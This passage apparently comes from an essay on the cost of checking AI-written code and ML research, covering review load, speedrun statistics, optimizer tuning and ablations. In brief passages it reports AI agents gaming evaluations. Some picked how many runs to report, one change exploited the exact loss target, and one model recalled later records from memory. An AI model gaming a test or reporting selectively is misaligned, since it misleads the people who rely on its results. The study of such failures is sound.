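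Newer evidence on harder tasks comes from a benchmark called FrontierCode. According to Hyrax (2026), the AI company Cognition asked more than 20 maintainers to write down what would make a change acceptable. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on the hardest subset in June 2026, met the standard on 13.4% of that subset. The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, which is a lot of work to make a reviewer's judgement repeatable.

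If half the changes that pass the tests fail review, each accepted change takes two reviews on average. The tests still save work by removing the worst candidates before review.

### Twice as many pull requests

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happens to code review when a whole company starts producing code faster. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

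Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Not all of this increase is due to AI. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that adopting and using AI tools multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Pull requests also got larger, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting their work to hit the target.

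Review changed more than output did:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merge rate | 91% | 85% |

Applying these shares to the monthly totals gives a rough estimate of human checking. The number of pull requests per developer per month that received a written comment from a human reviewer rose only from about 8 to about 9, while the number that no human reviewed rose from about 2 to 14. The volume of code doubled over the same period, and AI reviewers and approvals without comment accounted for most of the increase.

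Producing a pull request had also become cheap. In April 2026 the firm spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. At $100 an hour, $19 would pay for less than 12 minutes of a reviewer's time. The $19 does not include the time engineers spent directing the tools.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is fairly good evidence, since a lot of broken code would have forced people to undo more of it.

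The revert rate is much weaker evidence that the lighter review was as good as the old one. Developers revert a change only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change and decides to remove the change rather than repair it. The rate also misses code that works but is hard to maintain. The merge rate is even less informative, because the firm had loosened the process that decides what gets merged. Bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones.

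The firm spent less human time per check, but nobody knows whether it kept the same confidence in the results. If AI review is less reliable than the human review it replaced, the firm has accepted more risk in exchange for speed. The gain in finished software may also be smaller than the gain in merged pull requests, which are an intermediate product.

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that "human code review has become a new bottleneck". It says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This is the company's own account, and it sells Claude. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the productivity gain.

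Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change before it is merged. Looking back, the company found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful because earlier checks had missed all of these bugs, but the other two thirds would still have reached users.

### Code that runs once

Shared research infrastructure, such as a library for training models on many GPUs, is a lot like the software in these examples. Many people use it for years, so its tests are worth the effort of writing. When the tests miss a bug, it will probably crash or slow down someone's training run, and that person will complain.

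A researcher might write a script in an afternoon to test whether a model does worse on long documents, run it once and report the result in a paper. Such scripts often have no tests, partly because nobody knows the right output before the experiment. A test can confirm that a data loader returns three batches, but not that a four-point drop in accuracy is correct.

Mistakes in these scripts also tend to go unnoticed. A script that cuts off long documents before they reach the model, or includes test examples in the training data, still runs to the end and prints a believable number. Only the person who wrote the script uses it, so nobody else comes across the mistake.

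Researchers have some quick checks for cases where the answer is known. An untrained classifier choosing among ten equally common categories should have an average loss of about ln 10, or 2.3. After training on randomly shuffled labels, its accuracy on new examples should stay near 10%. Each check takes minutes and rules out certain faults, but the script with the shortened documents would pass both. To catch that error, someone has to read the code with the research question in mind, or write a second version independently and compare the results.

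The following figures are assumptions, and they leave out the cost of computation, but they show how much the ratio can move:

| | Writing | Checking | Ratio | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library change: run tests, skim the code | 8 hours | 0.5 hours | 0.06 | 17 |
| Library change: run tests, read everything | 8 hours | 2 hours | 0.25 | 5 |
| One-off script: read it, try known cases | 4 hours | 2 hours | 0.5 | 3 |
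| One-off script: write a second version | 4 hours | 4 hours | 1 | 2 |

AI may be writing an even larger share of the code that gets the least checking. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. Anthropic notes that this estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only merged code. The two numbers come from different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

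AI could also reduce the work of writing the second version of a script. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistake, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately. Another option is to write tests for a script and reuse it. If a group uses one evaluation script for forty experiments, six hours spent writing tests for it adds only nine minutes to each.

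## Short training runs with a fixed target

Researchers who work on the same problem can also share one measuring script. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, works this way. Entrants may change the model's design and how it learns, but they all use the same hardware, data and target, so ideas are judged by training time.

The task in Keller Jordan's *modded-nanogpt* is to reach a validation loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on. It is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the word (or piece of a word) that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 27. Jordan chose this target to match Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2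 model.

In April, METR (2026) counted 77 records in the contest by 36 contributors, who had cut the time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* gave the record as 79.7 seconds and claimed that the company's own AI system had reached 77.5 seconds.

### What a record has to show

The same code takes almost the same time on every run, but its final loss varies with the random seed. An entrant therefore has to submit enough runs to show, with a p-value under 0.01, that the average loss is below 3.28. If the true average were 3.28, a result this good would occur by chance less than once in a hundred attempts.

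djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes an entry by three Yale students. They added a small correction to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and used the improvement to train for 30 fewer steps. They ran each version ten times:

| Version | Scheduled steps | Average time | Average loss | Spread of loss between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
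| Previous record | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.27941 | 0.00145 |
| Previous record, cut short | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.28316 | 0.00093 |
| With the correction | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.27865 | 0.00105 |

Simply cutting the run short saved the most time but missed the target. The corrected version saved about half a second and reached it.

The students report a p-value of about 0.0014 for the difference in loss between their version and the previous record, but their figures give that value when the new version is compared with the target loss of 3.28. Comparing the two versions with each other gives about 0.1, so ten runs of each don't establish that the new version has the lower loss. The entry doesn't need a lower loss, because the contest only requires a faster run that still reaches the target.

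### How many runs a comparison takes

Most training research has no fixed target. A researcher compares a new method with a baseline, and the results of both vary with the random seed. If the true gain equals the standard deviation between seeds and the researcher runs each method once, the worse method scores better about a quarter of the time.

With *n* runs of each method, the difference between the two averages has a typical random error of σ√(2/*n*), called its standard error. The researcher accepts the new method if the difference exceeds *z*₁ standard errors, where a larger *z*₁ means fewer false acceptances. To notice a real gain reliably, the researcher needs δ to lie a further *z*₂ standard errors above that threshold. Setting δ equal to (*z*₁ + *z*₂)σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

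*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²(σ/δ)².

If a useless method should have a 1% chance of passing, *z*₁ is 2.33. If a method with gain δ should have an 80% chance of passing (the test's power), *z*₂ is 0.84. The test then takes about 20 runs per method when δ = σ, and about 80 when δ = σ/2.

The table shows the time this takes on one machine with eight GPUs, excluding start-up. The last column uses a larger training run, which took 3.04 hours and cost about $73 in January 2026, according to a post by Karpathy quoted by Willison (2026).

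| Gain | Runs of each method | Total for 80-second runs | Total for 3.04-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 5 | 13 minutes | 30 hours, $730 |
| σ | 20 | 53 minutes | 5 days, $2,900 |
| σ/2 | 80 | 3.6 hours | 20 days, $11,700 |
| σ/4 | 320 | 14 hours | 81 days, $46,700 |

In the students' results for the speedrun, cutting 30 of about 1,480 steps raised the loss by 0.00375. At that rate, a method that needs 1% fewer steps would lower the loss by about 0.0019 at the same step count, and confirming the improvement takes about 12 runs each of the method and the baseline. Confirming a 0.3% reduction in steps takes nearly 140 runs of each, or about six hours of machine time even at 80 seconds per run.

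A fixed target reduces the number of runs needed to check a result. Since 3.28 is an exact number, the entrant has to run only the new version, and the factor of 2 drops out of the formula. Showing that a version's average is below the target by one σ takes about 10 runs, compared with 40 across both methods to show that one beats the other by the same amount.

Ignoring small gains also saves runs. The rules of a similar contest, in *record submissions*, require an improvement of at least 0.005 over the leader. If runs there vary about as much as in the speedrun, two runs of each version are enough to detect a gain of that size. But in the speedrun, 0.005 corresponds to about 2.7% of training time, and many recent records improved on the previous one by less than that.

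### The checking ratio for a speedrun record

In July, METR (2026) published estimates of how much work the records had taken. Two leading contributors said they had spent about 142 hours, or 24 hours per record, on six records that together cut the training time by 9.8%. Most of that time went to ideas that failed. One record took 40 hours, although the final change was small.

A sceptic can run the old and new versions ten times each in 27 minutes, for about $11 at the price Karpathy paid. If reading the change and setting up the machine take another two hours, the checking ratio is about 0.1 and the speed-up ceiling is about 11. METR warns that its estimate leaves out some of the work behind the records, such as other people's research that inspired them, so the true ratio may be lower.

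This check tests only whether the new code reaches a loss of 3.28 sooner on this model. Finding out whether an improvement also works on larger models takes larger runs. Some improvements have, including Muon, a method for updating a model's weights that first appeared in the speedrun and that developers later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets an AI agent run experiments overnight to lower a model's loss within a fixed training time. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* (bhavsarpratik, 2026) describes the loop. The agent edits a single training file, trains a small model for five minutes on one GPU, keeps the change if the validation score improved, and tries again. That allows at most 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

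*Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that agents made 110 changes in 12 hours to the code of nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small chatbots. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Karpathy found about 20 changes whose gains added up and carried over to a larger model. The small model had 12 layers and the larger one had 24, according to MarketNews.

These are Karpathy's own results, but his test on a model twice as deep makes them more convincing. A change that looked good on the small model only because of a lucky seed would be unlikely to help on the larger one too. The test therefore checked both whether the gains were real and whether they carried over to a deeper model.

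Without a test like that, a loop that decides whether to keep each change after one run will make many mistakes. A change with no effect has about an even chance of beating a single run of the old code. Once the loop has kept a lucky score, the next change has to beat it, so the loop may also reject real but small improvements.

### Picking the best of many trials

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect and runs each one once. The best score will still look like an improvement. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5σ better than the true mean (1.5σ for 10 trials and 3.2σ for 1,000). With the speedrun's σ of about 0.00145, the false gain is 0.0036. This is nearly the improvement the students needed to cut 30 steps, so the agent would appear to have found a 2% speed-up.

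The remedy is to rerun the winner with new seeds and ignore the score that made it the winner. Running 100 changes once each, then the winner and the baseline 20 times each, takes 140 runs, compared with 2,020 for running all 100 changes and the baseline 20 times each.

Repeating the training with new seeds doesn't remove every source of error. If the agent has compared hundreds of versions on the same validation text, it may have chosen changes that suit that text in particular, and their advantage will reappear in every repeat. Checking for this requires text that wasn't used in the search. FineWeb is large enough to supply more, so the main difficulty is remembering to set some aside.

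In a July study, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a speedrun record from March 2026, starting from a training time of about 86 seconds. METR told the agents to confirm promising versions with eight runs, and then reran each reported improvement more than 40 times. The gains reported by OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in these reruns. Newer models had found real improvements, about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, but these were smaller than their original scores had indicated.

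The contest's maintainer then read the changes from the two best models and judged about 70% of them good enough to merge. He would have rejected some of the others even though they shortened the run. One of these stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of the target. Rerunning the code would not have revealed that this trick depends on the exact target. The changes he would accept accounted for about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5.

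Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most of these searches, so a free language model would have saved no more than about 30% unless it chose better experiments. METR thinks its set-up wasted computation, so a more careful agent could probably have done the same work for less.

### What longer searches have achieved

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce progress that people have already made. In each of its 19 tasks, agents received the code for one record and had to match the next. Some agents also received hints, ranging from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. The best models of mid-2025 struggled even with detailed hints.

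Newer models should do better, but some of the improvement may come from memory. When METR started agents from a record set in November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 named improvements made after that record and applied them from memory. METR excluded those runs from its main results and instead started agents from a record recent enough that the models showed no knowledge of later improvements.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger search on a version of the contest that counts training steps. This version allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the rule for updating the model's weights. Over two weeks, agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs, and people intervened about 100 times. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, when the human record was 2,990. The agents had access to other entrants' ideas, and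 when the company required them to propose new ones, none worked.

These agents added components much more readily than they removed them. When Prime Intellect had them test removing each component, dropping the harmful ones and retuning the rest improved Opus 4.7's result by about 20 steps. Some of the harmful components may have helped when the agent added them and become harmful after later changes, while others may never have helped.

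The search used about 14,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 per run. Confirming the winner with eight more runs would take about 11 GPU-hours, less than a thousandth of the total. Human contributors had mostly experimented on a single GPU to save money, so the agents used far more compute to produce a result, but checking it still took about the same amount.

In August Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* explains that agents in earlier tests had exploited their freedom to choose how many training runs to report. If an agent can keep adding runs until the average is good enough, a useless change has far more than a 1% chance of passing. The new rules therefore required exactly eight runs, on seeds the agent couldn't change, with an average below 3.27859. A version whose true average was 3.28 would have about one chance in a thousand of passing,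 but among 100 such versions there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one passed.

Claude Fable 5 did best, cutting the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in nearly nine days. This was about 82% of the reduction needed to match the best human claim of 2,600. Opus 5 came second with 2,920 steps and Moonshot's Kimi K3 third with 2,930. The company found no fundamentally new method in any run.

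These rankings are uncertain for the same reason that single training runs are. Two searches by the same model differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so a gap of 10 steps between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 means little. Prime Intellect also started at least three searches for most models and continued only the most promising, so each model's published result is better than its typical one. Fable 5's lead of nearly 200 steps is much less likely to be due to luck.

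The better agents dealt with noise more carefully. In 62 of about 100 searches, the agent measured for itself how much the loss varied between seeds, and these searches tended to rank near the top. In 42, the agent also found that repeating a run with the same seed changes the loss slightly, because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the difference between seeds. Comparing two versions on the same seed can therefore reveal smaller gains without more runs, at least when the versions are similar enough for a lucky seed to help both.

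Agents did less well in Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, which reports that Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered only 9.3% of the progress people had made over several months. The agents' gains came mostly from adjusting numerical settings. They had less than three days, whereas Fable 5's best result took nearly nine. Recursive, however, says its system improved the best known score on the autoresearch task from 0.9372 to 0.9109, equivalent to reaching the old score 1.3 times as fast. It has published files from its searches so that others can inspect them.

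### Anthropic's training-code task

Before releasing each new model, Anthropic gives it code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

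A 52-fold speed-up is so large that timing noise hardly matters. One run each of the old and new code would be enough to confirm it, provided the correctness checks were sound. The main risk is a flaw in those checks, as it was for Sakana's kernels.

The size of the speed-up depends a lot on the starting code. Anthropic's task leaves room for enormous improvements, whereas METR's agents started from code that people had been refining for nearly two years, and gained about 1%. Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, and considers comparisons between models, and with a person on the same task, more informative. In eleven months, Claude went from doing slightly worse than a person given most of a day to doing far better.

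## Hyperparameter and optimizer comparisons

Most claims about training methods are broader than a speedrun record, which is a claim about one model and one target. For example, a researcher might propose a new optimizer and report that it trains language models faster than AdamW, the standard choice, implying that it will also do so for models nobody has trained yet.

AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight *w*: *m*, the average of recent gradients (how steeply the loss rises as the weight increases), and *v*, the average of their squares. Each step replaces *w* with

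*w* − η*m*/(√*v* + ε) − ηλ*w*.

The learning rate η sets the size of each step, the weight decay λ pulls weights towards zero, and ε prevents division by zero. These are hyperparameters, settings that the researcher chooses and the model doesn't learn. Others include the batch size (how much text the model processes per step) and the warm-up (the number of steps over which the learning rate rises to its full value).

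Muon, the optimizer that came out of the speedrun, updates a whole matrix of weights at once. It factors the averaged gradient as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of the directions of change, and steps along *UV*ᵀ, which gives every direction equal strength. SOAP, Shampoo and Kron also use matrix operations.

Each optimizer has its own best settings. Lion does best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so giving both the same value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. A fair check therefore includes retuning the baseline. Schmidt and colleagues found in 2021 that unequal tuning could explain most of the speed-ups claimed for an earlier generation of optimizers.

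### What the check costs

The cost of the check is roughly

tuning trials × seeds × model sizes × cost per run.

The compute needed per run rises steeply with model size. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word), and a common rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, doubling the number of parameters also doubles the number of tokens, so the compute quadruples.

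Suppose a sceptic tries 50 settings of the baseline at each of four sizes, then repeats the best one with two more seeds. On H100 GPUs running at 40% of their top speed, the check takes:

| Parameters | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 52 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 1.4 | 74 |
| 300 million | 7.6 | 390 |
| 520 million | 23 | 1,180 |
| 1.2 billion | 121 | 6,300 |

The total is about 8,000 GPU-hours, or $24,000 at the price Karpathy paid. The largest model accounts for 79% of it, mostly for tuning, since seeds add little if the sceptic repeats only the best setting. A sceptic who could predict the right settings for that model from the smaller ones, and train it only three times, would need about 2,000 GPU-hours.

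The ratio of checking compute to production compute depends on how much tuning the inventor skipped. An inventor who tuned both methods at all four sizes would have used 16,000 GPU-hours, and retuning the baseline would take half that. But an inventor who tuned only the new method, on the smallest model, and ran the baseline once would have used about 72 GPU-hours. Checking that inventor's claim for the 1.2-billion-parameter model means tuning both methods, which takes at least 4,000 GPU-hours, over 50 times as much. An AI agent would need the same GPU-hours unless it found good settings in fewer tries.

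### Retuning AdamW

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) checked ten optimizers besides AdamW in this way, using the four model sizes in the table and one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. Inventors of new optimizers had typically claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times.

They tuned in three phases:

- For six combinations of model size and data, they varied one hyperparameter at a time while holding the others fixed. They kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until nothing helped.
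- For six more combinations, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with scale. For AdamW there were four of these, and for Muon only the learning rate.
- For the largest model, they fitted a formula to the twelve sets of results and used it to predict the best settings.

To measure a new optimizer's speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as the amount of data grew, and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

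Many earlier papers took their AdamW settings from the 2020 GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. An optimizer that looked twice as fast as AdamW with the GPT-3 settings might therefore have been no faster than tuned AdamW. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best was about 1.1 times as fast. At that size, Muon averaged 66.98 on ten standard tests, compared with 67.15 for AdamW.

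A baseline can be weak even after tuning. The Sophia paper, which claimed a 2x speed-up for its new optimizer, tuned the learning rate of its AdamW baseline, but its code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate much lower than usual. In Wen and colleagues' set-up, Sophia brought no significant gain on models below half a billion parameters.

Rankings also change with training length. Muon did best with up to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports a similar crossover between Muon and SOAP. Semenov and colleagues, who ran a comparable benchmark at about the same time, ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to Semenov's much smaller batches, so each ranking may be right for its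 own conditions.

### Does Muon's advantage shrink?

Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that such declines come from poor settings on the larger models. They used μP, which adjusts the learning rate so that each step changes a layer's output by about the same amount whatever its width, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared with the wrong scaling rules.

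Small tuning errors matter because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to *C*^(−α), where *C* is compute, a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in compute 1/α times as large. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05, at which a 2% difference in loss looks like a 40% difference in compute.

Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again measured a gain of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. When they replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant, the gain rose to 20–30%. At 8 billion parameters, the modified Muon finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but they chose the settings for both runs by hand, which the first study had warned against.

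The same problem affects comparisons between versions of Muon. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a proposed change to Muon's weight decay and finds that about 90% of the reported gain disappears once ordinary Muon gets equal tuning. The remaining gain grew with model size, but this trend is based on three sizes, the largest with only 15 million active parameters (those the model uses for any one token).

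*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on a much larger model, with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active), trained on 3 trillion tokens. Muon did better while using batches two to three times as large, which lets a developer spread the work over more GPUs. Wen and colleagues measured a different advantage. By the arithmetic used earlier, one such run takes about 38,000 GPU-hours and costs $114,000, so trying 50 settings would cost nearly $6 million.

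Developers have also adopted Muon for GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). This is good evidence that Muon works on large models, but it doesn't show how well a carefully tuned AdamW would have done.

Even a fair comparison of loss can miss what users care about. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon and AdamW models after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. The AdamW models did better when given enough initial training data, and larger models reached that point with fewer tokens per parameter.

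### A tuning budget fixed in advance

AlgoPerf, a competition run by the MLCommons consortium, prevents unequal tuning by giving every entrant the same budget. Entrants submit an optimizer and the ranges to search for its settings, and the organisers do the tuning. They draw five settings from those ranges, train with each, and record the shortest time to reach a target. They repeat this with five seeds and take the median.

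The first competition had eight tasks, including translation and speech recognition, all run on identical machines with eight GPUs. It also included six variants of these tasks that entrants hadn't seen, to discourage them from fitting their methods to the test. In a self-tuning track, each submission got one trial per seed, and any time it spent tuning itself counted towards its score.

Scoring one submission in the competition's main track took 14 × 5 × 5 = 350 runs. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports an average of 3,469 machine-hours for each of these submissions. The whole competition took about 49,240 machine-hours, or more than five and a half years on one machine. The paper proposes dropping the unseen variants and using three seeds instead of five. The change in seeds alone would cut the number of runs by 40%.

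Ten teams made 18 submissions. Five beat the baseline in the main track, and one did in the self-tuning track. The main-track winner, a version of Shampoo, trained about 28% faster than the baseline on average, and the self-tuning winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, about 8% faster. These gains are more trustworthy than most inventors' claims about their own optimizers because the teams didn't tune the baseline or run the comparison.

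*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest self-tuning results, which cover 13 submissions, each using essentially one group of settings for nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. AdEMAMix, which adds a slow average of past gradients to AdamW, came second. But this entry phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, and the longest task was expected to take about 113,000, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. A version that really used the slow average came twelfth, but someone who saw only the ranking would have credited the slow average for the second-place result.

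Muon came sixth. To find out how much its settings mattered, the researchers tried 100 configurations each of Muon and NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. They scored each configuration by dividing the time allowed by the time it needed, partly by extrapolation, so higher is better:

| | NAdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each task | 1.51 | 1.97 |
| One group of settings for all tasks | 0.99 | 0.93 |

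Muon is clearly better than AdamW when it can be tuned for each task, but slightly worse when it can't. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) supports this for small models. With one randomly chosen configuration, Muon fell an average of 13.7% short of the best result, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. A claim that one optimizer beats another is therefore incomplete unless it states the tuning budget.

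### Gains that depend on scale

AlgoPerf fixes the size of its models, so it can't show whether its results hold at other sizes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) studied how much an innovation's value depends on scale. It defines the innovation's gain as *f*(*C*) if the new method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) compute to match what the old one achieves with *C*.

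An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the well-known innovations on small models and found a combined gain of 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations outside these tests still left the total below 100 times.

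Scale can explain much of the gap. Suppose the reducible part of the loss falls as *C*^(−*a*) with the old method and as *C*^(−*b*) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

*f*(*C*) = *kC*^(1 − *a*/*b*),

where *k* is a constant. If *a* = *b*, the gain is the same at every scale. If *a* is 0.08 and *b* is 0.10, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. A method that saves a researcher almost nothing at 10¹⁸ operations, with a gain of 1.1, would then have a gain of nearly 7 at 10²². If *b* is smaller than *a*, the gain shrinks and eventually becomes a loss.

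Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM grows with scale. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. They extrapolated that it would be 352 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute. Most other innovations, including the switch from a simpler optimizer to Adam (AdamW's predecessor), seemed to give the same gain at every scale tested.

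The result extrapolates far beyond the models tested, which had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, so a small error in either exponent would change it a lot. The researchers also acknowledge that better tuning might have improved their LSTMs, a common concern with baselines.

A test on small models can therefore make a method look better than it will be on a large model, as with Muon if Wen and colleagues are right. It can also lead researchers to discard a method that would have become valuable at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even do worse than the baseline at small scale and better at large scale.

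### Predicting large runs from small ones

A sceptic who can't afford a large run can train several small models and extrapolate the trend. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fits loss = *AC*^(−α) to three optimizers and finds nearly the same α for each, about 0.05. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a chosen loss (confidence interval 1.49 to 1.63). The nearly equal exponents imply that this advantage should persist on larger models. But the interval comes from refitting the curve to resampled points, so it doesn't account for a poorly tuned baseline or a trend that changes outside the tested range.

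Such a trend has misled the field before. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues fitted scaling laws and advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models and little on more data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Other researchers have since traced Kaplan's error partly to small models and a fixed learning-rate warm-up. In the range Kaplan tested, the two approaches perform about equally well, so more runs at those sizes would hardly have exposed the mistake. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 following Kaplan's advice would have wasted nearly three quarters of a developer's compute.

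Predicting good settings for a larger model has worked better, at least when the increase in size is small. Wen and colleagues checked their formula against a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, a little over twice the size of the largest model they had tuned, and its settings for AdamW gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. The rule in their follow-up study kept the best learning rate within a factor of about 1.4 across a wide range of widths and depths, compared with a factor of 2 to 4 for the usual versions of AdamW and Muon. Batch size is harder to allow for. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) tests over 200 rules for adjusting settings as batch size changes, and none works well in both of the training set-ups studied.

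This evidence supports using small runs to choose settings for a model a few times larger, which is enough to cut the compute the sceptic needs from 8,000 GPU-hours to 2,000. It gives much less reason to trust a predicted ranking of optimizers at a scale nobody has tried. One run each of Muon and AdamW could test Wen and colleagues' forecast for 7 billion parameters, at a total cost of about $25,000. But if Muon lost, its supporters could reasonably blame the settings, and trying 50 settings for each optimizer would cost about $1.2 million.

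## Ablations and replications of whole papers

Machine learning researchers usually claim both that their method improves a score and that they know which parts of it produced the improvement. A method might have six components, including a new attention layer, a different learning-rate schedule and a filter for the training data, and readers want to know which ones to copy. The usual evidence is an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes.

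### What an ablation costs

The simplest ablation of a method with six components trains the full method and six versions that each lack one component. With three seeds per version, this takes 7 × 3 = 21 runs. Testing every combination of components takes 2⁶ × 3 = 192 runs, because each component can be present or absent.

The cheaper design measures only what each component adds when the other five are present. Suppose components A and B both keep training stable, and either is enough on its own. The model's accuracy might then be:

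| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 70% | 75% |
| With A | 75% | 75% |

Removing A alone doesn't lower the score, and neither does removing B alone, so the 21-run ablation makes both look useless, even though removing both lowers the score by five points. The opposite error occurs when two components work only as a pair. If only the version with both reached 75%, removing either would lower the score by five points, and adding the two losses would overstate the pair's contribution as ten points instead of five.

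The interaction between A and B is

(accuracy with both) − (with A only) − (with B only) + (with neither).

The interaction is −5 in the first case, +5 in the second, and zero when the contributions add up. Removing one component at a time can't measure it, because no run lacks both components. Six components form 15 pairs, and also training a version without each pair brings the total to 66 runs.

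A fractional factorial design is a compromise that takes less compute than training every combination. The researcher trains only the 32 combinations with an even number of components, once each. Every component is present in 16 runs and absent in 16, so the standard error of its average effect is σ√(2/16), or 0.35σ, compared with 0.82σ for the 21-run design. The researcher can also estimate all 15 pairwise interactions, as long as interactions among four or more components are negligible. But most of these runs train versions with several components missing, and some of those may not train properly.

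Three seeds are also very few. By the formula used earlier for comparing two methods, three runs of each version are enough to reliably detect a component's effect only if it is at least about 2.6σ. Removing a component can also change the best learning rate, so a fair ablation retunes each version, which multiplies the number of runs again. Confirming the ablation takes as many runs as the original did.

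### Choosing the ablations

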